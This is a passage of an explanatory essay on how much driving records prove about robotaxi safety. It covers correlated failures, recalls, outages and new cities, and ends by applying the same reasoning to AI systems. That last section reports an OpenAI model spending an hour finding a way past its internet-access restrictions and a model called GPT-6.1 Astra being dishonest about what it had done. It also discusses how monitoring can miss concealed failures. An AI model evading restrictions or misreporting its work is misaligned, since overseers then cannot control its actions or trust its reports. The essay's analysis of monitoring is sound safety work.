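A design effect of 2 would double the distance needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%, from 8.8 billion miles to 17.6 billion. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is more robust, since even a design effect of 10 would only widen its range from 79–85% to roughly 70–90%. Nobody can estimate the design effect for deaths from Waymo's record, because two fatal crashes are too few to measure clustering.

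### One cause, many cars

A map error, a power cut, a failed remote service or a cyberattack can disable hundreds of cars within minutes. The relevant measure of exposure to such an event is the number of occasions when it could have occurred, regardless of how many miles the cars drove between them.

Suppose a fleet has operated for three years without a fleet-wide failure, and that each year has the same independent chance $p$ of one. The chance of three trouble-free years is $(1-p)^3$. Setting this to 5% gives

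$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

After three years without a fleet-wide failure, the annual probability of one could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, whether the fleet drove a million miles or a billion. Ten years without one would lower that limit to 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take 298 years.

Operating in several cities provides more evidence about local triggers, such as power cuts. Three years in five cities make 15 city-years, and if power cuts in different cities are independent, the limit for each city is 18% a year. But a faulty update or a failed data centre may affect all five cities together, so the fleet has only three years of evidence about those triggers.

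Average death rates don't show this kind of risk. Suppose two hypothetical fleets each drive 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace, and each cause an average of two deaths a year. In fleet A, every death happens in a separate crash. Fleet B averages one death a year in separate crashes and also has a 1% chance each year of a single event that kills 100 people.

Over three years, fleet A would average six deaths, or 1.0 per 100 million miles. Fleet B would have a 97% chance of avoiding the mass event, in which case it would average three deaths, or 0.5 per 100 million miles. It would then appear twice as safe as fleet A, although the two fleets have the same expected deaths.

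Given these figures, someone who cares only about expected deaths would have no preference between the fleets. Hospitals and ambulance services would probably prefer fleet A, since they can cope better with a hundred deaths spread over decades than with a hundred in one evening. But three years of driving would probably not reveal fleet B's extra risk.

Human drivers' errors are mostly independent. A driver who falls asleep in Phoenix has no effect on drivers in Austin. Fog and ice can cause many crashes at once, and drivers sometimes copy each other's mistakes, but no single error changes how everyone drives the next day. If the 32,719 American road deaths of 2013 had all been independent, chance would typically have moved the total by only about 181, or 0.6%. A few years of human driving therefore predict the next year's risk much better than a few years of driving by a fleet like B.

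### When an assessor doubts independence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how much confidence a failure-free record can support if the tests might not be independent. They studied software that acts only when needed, such as the software in a nuclear power station's protection system, and counted each time it is needed as one test.

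Their model has two unknowns: the chance $x$ that the software fails on any given demand, and the chance $q$ that one failure is followed immediately by another. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-q)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $q$ equals $x$, the tests are independent and the formula becomes $(1-x)^n$, as in the constant-rate model. When $q$ is larger than $x$, failures come in clusters, with long runs of successes between them.

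Suppose the software fails on one demand in 10,000. If the tests are independent, it has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 in a row. If $q$ is 0.9, it fails just as often overall, but its failures come in clusters averaging ten, so its chance of passing all 30,000 rises to 74%. If $q$ is 1, every test gives the same result as the one before, so the software has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

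Salako and Zhao then applied conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor gives a full prior for $x$ but only a probability that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that $q$ is larger than $x$. Their theorem gives the lowest confidence the assessor could have in a target failure rate, given those beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises to a peak and eventually falls to zero if the assessor allows any possibility of positive correlation, but rises towards certainty if the assessor rules it out.

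A simplified example shows why more successes can reduce confidence. Suppose the software must fail at most once in 10,000 demands. An assessor gives a 75% chance that it is good and fails once in 100,000 demands, and a 25% chance that it is bad and fails once in 1,000. Because the assessor is unsure whether the test results are independent, the 25% includes a 5% chance that the software is bad and its tests all give the same result.

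| Failure-free tests | Confidence in the target, if certain of independence | Confidence with the 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 86% |
| 6,000 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 300,000 | almost 100% | 43% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | less than 0.1% |

If the tests are independent, the first few thousand successes rule out bad software. But even good software should fail about once in 100,000 demands, so a million successes without a failure are better explained by tests that are too alike to expose one. With a 5% doubt about whether the tests are independent, the assessor never reaches 95% confidence.

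Salako and Zhao suggest that such a record may arise because the tests are too easy to be representative, or because whoever checks the results is missing failures. Investigating these possibilities can justify reducing the doubt, but running more of the same tests cannot.

The fall to zero depends on the assessor believing that even good software must fail eventually. Early results suggest that the problem largely disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, because fault-free software would never fail. Few engineers would claim this for a whole driving system, though they might for a simple safety monitor.

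The theorem covers only failure-free records and unchanging software, so it does not give a required mileage for a fleet like Waymo's. But it shows that a small doubt about whether tests are independent can outweigh a very large number of successes.

### Faults in the software

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In November, Cruise issued a recall to update the software in 950 cars.

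Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a few million driverless miles at the time. At those rates, the chance of no such crash in 5 million miles is 61% to 95%, so a clean record over that distance would have been weak evidence that the fault did not exist.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling it backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software predicted the pickup's movement wrongly. Because both cars ran the same software, they were quite likely to make the same mistake. Two such crashes would have been very unlikely if every mile were independent. That month Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.13 million miles. It updated its cars and recalled the earlier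 software in February 2024.

The school-bus fault affected a much larger fleet, all 3,067 of Waymo's cars capable of driverless operation, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted. Waymo's software had long included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while children might still have been crossing.

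Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and found the first known case on 22 September. Police issued 12 citations before the company finished updating every car on 17 November, but no collisions resulted.

By the end of September, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million driverless miles. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Almost all of those miles came from software versions in which the fault had not appeared. The remaining miles provided evidence about the fault only when a car met a stopped school bus.

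Waymo's motorway failures clustered even more clearly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 times its cars entered motorway construction zones. One was on 11 April 2026 and five were on 19 April, all in Phoenix. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, after which Waymo restricted motorway driving.

If 13 independent events had fallen at random over those 38 days, the chance of seven on the same day would have been about one in two million. This calculation is rough because Waymo limited its motorway driving for part of that time, but chance is still an implausible explanation. The company's main safety comparison leaves out motorways, so its 220.6 million miles to March contained no evidence on this risk.

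### Fleets that stopped

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road.

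Invented figures show how quickly such a queue can grow. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 30, nobody waits long. If the cars send 60, the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. Staff could handle a hundred small outages at 30 requests a minute without seeing any sign of this problem. Waymo says its method had worked in smaller outages.

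Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis waiting for an answer from the remote service were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the service treats each car as independent.

The number of stopped cars is uncertain. An account published by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts it at more than 1,500. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet.

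According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles before the outage, so the 1,600 stoppages average only about 16 per million miles, but nearly all of them happened in one city on one day. A stopped car that delays an ambulance also isn't counted as a crash. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported Koopman's argument that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

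A similar failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis operated by the internet company Baidu stopped in traffic after what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

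Police reported no injuries. A commentary from a Chinese technology site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the stopped cars caused several rear-end collisions and that one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours. It attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud service, which made each car follow its emergency procedure and stop where it was. Baidu had not published the cause or the fix when it resumed service in some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

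Singh wrote in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that, before the failure, Baidu had reported more than 190 million kilometres (118 million miles) without a safety driver in the car. The Los Angeles Times described the failure as the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China, so those miles were almost no evidence about how the fleet would behave if every car lost its connection at once.

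If the commentary's explanation is right, the emergency procedure created the hazard. Zhao and colleagues' case for trusting a car before road testing relies partly on a simple monitor that can bring it to a safe stop. Stopping may be the best response for one faulty car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars stop on busy roads. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance by themselves.

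### Correcting every car at once

One advantage of a shared fault over separate human errors is that a company can correct it in every car. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the whole fleet away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. No authority could change the behavior of several thousand human drivers that quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected cars.

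Correcting a shared fault quickly can prevent a lot of harm. A fault that injures someone once every 10 million miles would cause about 21 injuries a year in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If the company removed the fault from every car within two weeks of the first injury, it could expect less than one more. A larger fleet also tends to find its faults sooner, because it covers the necessary distance in less time.

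These benefits depend on the correction working. Austin's school district reported five more school-bus incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes another case. On 12 January 2026, the software stopped the car and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The NTSB found that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

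NHTSA's investigation of the school-bus remedy began in November 2026 and covers 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This suggests that later changes helped, but a car is cited only if someone sees it and reports it, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of how often the cars passed stopped buses.

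The motorway remedy did not last either. Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June, but on 19 November it filed another recall because its cars might enter closed motorway lanes and keep driving. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered construction zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions, with no injuries. Waymo was still working on the new remedy. The same day, it filed a second recall for cars that might not follow an officer directing traffic. That fault had caused one collision, and Waymo had finished updating its cars to fix it on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

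Most of these faults hurt few people or nobody at first, which gave the companies time to respond, but a company can't count on an early warning. In fleet B, the first sign of the shared fault would be the event that killed 100 people.

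## When the roads and conditions change

A fleet's record predicts its future crashes only if its future miles resemble its past ones. Those miles may differ even if the software stays the same. A company can send the same cars to a new city, onto motorways or out into snow, and other road users may drive differently once they get used to robotaxis.

### The mix of driving

Suppose an analyst sorts a fleet's miles into kinds of driving, such as dry streets by day, rain, or motorways at night. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the miles and has an event rate of $\lambda_i$, the overall rate is

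$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i\lambda_i$$

A car's overall crash rate is an average across driving conditions, just as it is across software versions. If a car crashes once per million miles in easy conditions and five times per million in hard ones, and 5% of its miles are hard, its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.2 crashes per million miles. If the hard share rises to 30%, the rate becomes 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 5, or 2.2. That is an 83% increase in crashes per mile with no change in the car.

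People crash more in hard conditions too, so the comparison with human drivers needs its own calculation. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles in easy conditions and eight times in hard ones, while a robotaxi fleet crashes 0.8 and eight times respectively. The fleet then has 80% fewer crashes in easy conditions and no advantage in hard ones. If 5% of miles were driven in hard conditions, the fleet would still have 72% fewer crashes overall, and few people would suspect a problem. At 30%, the reduction would be 43%.

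Human drivers' crash rates vary greatly between places. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) quotes Waymo's research on the 50 most populous American urban areas, which found that drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis had 8.4 times as many fatal-crash involvements per mile as those in Boston. Waymo's injury-crash rates differ much less between cities than the human benchmarks do, so a robotaxi fleet that moved from Boston to Memphis would not necessarily become 8.4 times as dangerous. Human rates are therefore a poor substitute for the fleet's own $\lambda_i$.

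Time of day also matters. In a July post on the same research, Waymo (2026) estimated that 189 of the crashes its cars had avoided, or 53%, would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. If the fleet drove a larger share of its miles during the day, it might avoid fewer crashes per mile even if it drove just as well.

### Reweighting the record

An analyst who knows how often the fleet crashed in each kind of driving can predict its rate for a new mix. If there were $x_i$ events in $n_i$ miles of kind $i$, and that kind will make up a share $w'_i$ of future driving, the prediction is

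$$\hat{\lambda}_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w'_i\,\frac{x_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose the fleet in the first example has driven 100 million miles, with 95 crashes in 95 million easy miles and 25 crashes in 5 million hard ones. If 30% of future miles are hard, reweighting gives an estimate of 2.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 2.8. Just 23 million miles driven in the new mix would give an equally precise estimate. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 25 crashes in hard conditions, so another 100 million easy miles would hardly narrow the range.

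The method also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the miles. If "hard" covers both drizzle and black ice, and the past hard miles were mostly driven in drizzle, the prediction for an icy city will be too low.

If the fleet has never driven in some condition, $n_i$ is zero and there is no data to reweight. Snow is an example for Waymo. auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that, by the company's own account, it hardly ever snows in the five areas covered by its safety comparison. By the rule of three, a million event-free miles in snow would show only that the event rate in snow is below about 3 per million miles. Driving 271 million miles in sunshine instead of one million would not lower this bound.

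A rate of 3 injury crashes per million miles is slightly below Waymo's average human benchmark of 3.77. Rarer events would take much longer to test. If 1% of Waymo's roughly 4 million weekly miles were on snow, averaged over the year, the fleet would cover about 2 million snowy miles a year. To show that it was no worse on snow than people are on average, it would need about six years without a serious crash, or 130 years without a death. It would need fewer miles if the benchmark were human driving in snow, which is probably more dangerous than average, but someone would first have to estimate the human rates in snow.

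### New cities

Waymo has widened its operating domain several times. In 2019, its Phoenix domain excluded heavy rain and dust storms. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), by October 2025 the company was confident about rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and was working on snow. It began offering motorway rides to the public in November 2025 and later expanded its airport service. *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company announced driverless rides in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the published comparison leaves out ten of them.

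Atlanta provides the best evidence so far that good results carry over to a new city. In 5.4 million miles of driving there up to March 2026, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark. By June, the distance had grown to 8.6 million miles and the reduction in injury crashes to 88%, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

These percentages come from very few crashes. If Waymo's injury-crash rate in Atlanta was within the range of its other cities, 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, the 86% figure is based on only three to five crashes. The true reduction could then be anywhere from about 60% to 97%, which still rules out a rate as high as that of human drivers. The Atlanta record is almost no evidence about serious crashes. Waymo had none in 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged 1.2 over that distance, but they would also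 have had a 30% chance of having none.

In Atlanta, the cars encountered new road layouts and new traffic but no snow, and the comparison there covers only surface streets. Results in one city also don't guarantee similar results in the next, since the Insurance Institute's figures varied widely between cities.

Waymo said in June that its results had held up even though its operating environment had changed substantially. A cumulative percentage is a weak test of this claim because most of the miles came before the changes. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals isolates the newest 50.7 million miles. These include about 26 injury crashes, compared with about 160 expected of human drivers, a reduction of 84% (95% range 76% to 89%), assuming Waymo did not revise its earlier counts or benchmarks between the two releases. This reduction supports Waymo's claim better than the cumulative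 figure does, but only for surface streets in the same five areas.

### Motorways

On motorways, Waymo found a weakness in its cars' driving that it could not have found from their record on surface streets. Its cars entered construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, for at least two reasons, according to its recall report to NHTSA. In Phoenix in April, six cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. A passenger quoted in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) described a car driving through cones and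 swerving around large trucks.

Waymo restricted motorway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more scope to help. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed some motorway driving on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public rides returned to Phoenix motorways on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

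Crash data would not have exposed the problem. Six of Waymo's cars had recently driven into roadworks in Phoenix. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that federal records at the time of the recall listed only four incidents involving the company's cars on or near the city's motorways, none of them in a construction zone.

Rare conditions are hard to test even when the fleet encounters them. If one motorway mile in a thousand passes through a closure, a million motorway miles would include 1,000 miles through closures. Having no failures in those miles would still be compatible with a failure every 333 miles through closures.

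A company can also reduce its risk by avoiding a condition, which lowers $w_i$ without changing $\lambda_i$. Waymo did this after the flood incident of April 2026, which happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Avoidance works for conditions the company can forecast or map, but it helps less with a barrier that someone put up that morning. KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) reported that a Waymo in the city recently drove past barricades into a farmers market without injuring anyone.

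### Winter

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026, covering about 60 square miles. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* describes the city as an important testing ground because of its winters. The cars have a system for clearing snow and ice from their sensors, and Waymo spent years preparing for winter in California's Sierra mountains and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KUNC that it is not yet known whether the cars are safer in Denver in bad weather and around roadworks.

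The Denver cars are also a different model, an electric van called the Ojai with Waymo's sixth-generation system. Much of the company's record comes from older cars with the fifth-generation system. An assessor therefore has to allow for new equipment and new weather together, and might not be able to tell which was responsible if the cars had a poor safety record in their first winter.

Waymo began driverless testing in Detroit in October. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a new city. The company maps the streets, drives for months with a person at the wheel, removes that person, carries only employees and then opens the service to the public. The supervised months are poor evidence about crash rates (the $\lambda_i$ in the mixture formula), but they establish how often the cars will meet ice, roadworks or unusual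 junctions (the shares $w'_i$).

Tesla and Waymo are both bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area. Tesla's cars use only cameras as sensors, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents the region's weather as a test of both systems. Snow may affect these sensors differently, so a good winter safety record for one company would be little evidence about the other.

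### Reusing evidence from another season

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues worked out how much an old record is worth when the car stays the same but the conditions change. They describe each season by how often the car meets each possible scenario, meaning a short stretch of traffic as it unfolds. The car has an unknown chance of failing in a randomly chosen winter scenario and another in a summer one. In their example, an assessor wants to claim that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

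- There is an 80% chance that the winter failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and the same chance for summer.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter.

Under conservative Bayesian inference, 1,000 earlier failure-free winter scenarios then reduce the number of summer scenarios needed by only about 120. The reduction levels off as the winter record grows.

One set of beliefs that satisfies all the inputs helps explain why. The last column gives the assessor's beliefs after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

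| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 84.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | almost 0 |
| Almost zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11.2% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4.1% |

Success in winter is evidence against the second and fourth possibilities, in which the car is bad in winter. Only summer driving can provide evidence against the third, in which the car is excellent in winter but inadequate in summer.

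The table also shows a problem with the published numbers. The researchers report a minimum confidence of 89.9% for this record, but these beliefs meet their stated conditions and give only 84.7%. For the 200 summer scenarios alone, they report 84.4%, but the formula for a single set of conditions gives 82.7%. The paper omits its proof, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear. Using the recalculated figures, the winter record adds at most two percentage points of confidence, as much as about 160 more summer scenarios would. The exchange rate of 120 is therefore plausible, but the gain in confidence looks smaller than the paper reports.

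### Justifying "no worse than"

The result depends heavily on the 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The researchers base this confidence on the share of adverse scenarios, which in their example falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. If adverse scenarios are five times as risky as the rest, the mixture formula gives a relative failure rate of 1.56 in winter and 1.36 in summer. Summer's rate is lower for any multiple above one.

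This reasoning assumes that each kind of scenario is as risky in summer as in winter. Summer may bring more cyclists and children onto the streets, making an "ordinary" scenario harder than it was in January. The fall from 14% to 9% is a reason to expect summer to be safer, but it does not explain why the confidence should be 90% rather than 80% or 99%.

Past moves to new areas are another possible source of confidence. Waymo started in Phoenix, and its comparison now includes four other areas. If all four moves went well, Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past projects gives a 5/6, or 83%, chance that the next one will too. But the moves can be judged only by injury crashes, because no single city has enough miles to support conclusions about deaths. Using the rule also means treating the next move as similar to the earlier ones, which is reasonable for Las Vegas but much less so for Minneapolis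 in January.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues considered the easy case, a change from winter to summer. Waymo is mostly moving from easier conditions to harder ones, and few assessors would be 90% confident that driving in snow is no more dangerous than driving in sunshine. Zhao and colleagues used the mathematics of their two-version theorem to analyse a move between cities. If an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its goal in the old city, but at most 10% confident that the new city is no worse, the guaranteed confidence that the car meets its goal in the new city is zero, however far the cars have driven.

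An assessor could instead make a weaker assumption, such as that snow is at most five times as dangerous for the car as its usual conditions. Waymo's injury-crash rate of 0.67 per million miles would then be at most 3.4 in snow, still slightly below the average human benchmark. But the conclusion would fail if the true multiple were six, and before the first winter nobody has the driverless data to tell whether it is five or six.

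### Three policies for a new city

When a company expands to a new city, a regulator could count all of its earlier evidence, none of it, or part of it. Suppose a fleet has had 35 injury crashes in 50 million miles elsewhere. It then has two in its first million miles in a new city, where human drivers have 3.5 injury crashes per million miles. The regulator gives partial credit by counting each old mile and crash as 2% of a new one.

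| Policy | Crashes and miles counted | Estimated rate per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry everything over | 37 in 51 million | 0.73 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Discount to 2% | 2.7 in 2 million | 1.35 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
| Discard | 2 in 1 million | 2.0 | 0.2 to 7.2 |

Carrying everything over is the only policy that shows an advantage over human drivers immediately, but it assumes that the new city is like the old ones. If the true local rate is 2.0 crashes per million miles, the pooled estimate will be too low for a long time, and the larger the old record, the longer the error will last. After 10 million local miles and 20 crashes, the pooled estimate would still be only 0.92, while the discounted estimate would have reached 1.9.

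Discarding the old evidence avoids that mistake and resembles the strict proven-in-use rule in IEC 61508. The policy is practical for injury crashes, since a modest fleet can collect a few million miles in a year or two. But a company would need 275 million death-free miles in every city, which makes the policy unworkable for deaths, and even Waymo could not yet have qualified in its first city.

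Discounting is more sensible in principle, but someone has to choose the discount, and the 2% here is arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues' method instead uses the assessor's confidence that the new city is no worse, which is easier to argue about than a percentage per mile. The result is as sensitive to this confidence as it was for software updates. At 80% confidence, the new city can require more death-free miles than the old one did, so an assessor might prefer to start again. Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, but that calculating the result both with and without it is informative.

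A regulator can apply different policies to different driving conditions in the same city. In Denver, it could count Waymo's dry-weather record almost in full for dry streets, after reweighting for the local mix of roads, but start the company's record for snow at zero miles. When it snowed, Waymo could then send out only a few cars until they had driven enough snowy miles to justify sending more.

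## What the road-mile problem implies for other AI systems

People also argue that chatbots and other AI systems must be safe because a great many people have used them without disaster. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process billions of queries a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. But the argument from accumulated use needs the same premises here as it does for cars, and several of them are harder to satisfy.

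### What developers claim

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, usually makes a weaker claim. In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI wrote that they had enabled it to deploy safe models "at the current level of capability". It credited its practices rather than its number of users, and added that those practices would have to change for its next frontier model.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company favors iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems step by step and learning from each release. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, which would require developers to treat each system with more caution than its abilities seem to warrant. It at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It now expects progress to be continuous, so that developers can learn from problems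 with today's systems how to make the next ones safer. It concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", but adds that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

A failure counts against a safety claim based on the absence of failures. Iterative deployment, however, depends on finding failures, so a developer would learn little from a release that revealed none.

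Learning from failures is reasonable only if the early failures are small. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, points out in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (The Straits Times, 2026) that aviation learnt through accidents. He urges AI developers not to wait for a catastrophe before building their safety arrangements.

### What counts as one use

If a billion interactions include no harmful ones, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about three in a billion. A service that handles a billion interactions a day could therefore still have about three harmful ones a day, or 1,100 a year. That rate would hardly matter for rude replies but would be intolerable for working instructions for a chemical weapon. To show at the same confidence level that it averages less than one harmful interaction a year, the service would need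 three years without any.

Most interactions give a particular harm no chance to occur. Suppose one request in a million asks for help with something dangerous. A billion interactions then include only 1,000 such requests, and even if none of them led to harm, 0.3% of dangerous requests could still lead to it. At a billion interactions a day, that would be three harmful cases a day. If dangerous requests became ten times as common, the same record would be compatible with 30 a day.

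The unit of exposure is less obvious for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using websites, than it is for cars. An agent may take a thousand actions in one task, so a developer could describe the same record as a billion actions or a million tasks. If every action carried the same small, independent chance of harm, the choice of unit would make no difference, because three harms per billion actions would equal three per million tasks.

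Total operating time can be misleading when the risk grows during a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, it spent an hour looking for a way past restrictions on its internet access and found one, where earlier models had given up. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. A million ten-minute sessions add up to 19 years of operation, but they provide no evidence about how an agent behaves after an hour.

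Salako and Muhammad had to make a similar choice for the monitor in an autonomous car. They counted the monitor's decisions rather than individual sensor readings, because only the decisions can be right or wrong. For a harm that builds up over a long task, the natural unit is the whole task, with long and short tasks counted separately.

### Harms that nobody notices

A crash leaves damage behind, and usually a witness. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice may never trace the result to the chatbot, and an agent's mistake may sit unnoticed in a file for months. If checkers would notice only a share $d$ of the harmful interactions, then $n$ interactions with no harm found give an upper bound of

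$$\frac{3}{dn}$$

Suppose a company's reviewers read one in 10,000 of its billion daily interactions and recognise half of the harmful ones they read. Then $d$, the fraction of harmful interactions they detect, is 0.00005. If they find none in a day, the upper bound on the rate of harmful interactions is 60 per million, or 60,000 a day. If they detected every harmful interaction, the bound would be three a day.

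Automated monitors can read every interaction, so $d$ becomes the share of harmful interactions that the monitor catches. Developers can estimate this share by planting known failures, although these may be easier to spot than real ones. They can also focus their checks on suspicious cases. OpenAI has announced LASER, a sampling method that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the data most worth examining. Such a sample contains more failures than a random one, so estimating a failure rate from it requires correcting for the selection method, as with importance sampling in a driving simulator.

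Concealment is a harder problem, because $d$ may be lowest for the most serious failures. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. A lack of user complaints about such a model would be poor evidence that it had behaved well.

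A company can also count only the failures that occur where it is monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused especially on the internal use of its most advanced models and on their training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. The wider monitoring could raise the number of recorded incidents even if the models behaved no worse, just as a change in crash-reporting rules can change a robotaxi company's crash count.

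Outsiders may count incidents in yet another way. California sued OpenAI that month, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports the attorney general's allegation that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that allegation. Even if the number is right, it can't be converted to a rate without a measure of exposure, just as a total of robotaxi crashes can't without the miles driven.

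### Comparisons without a human driver

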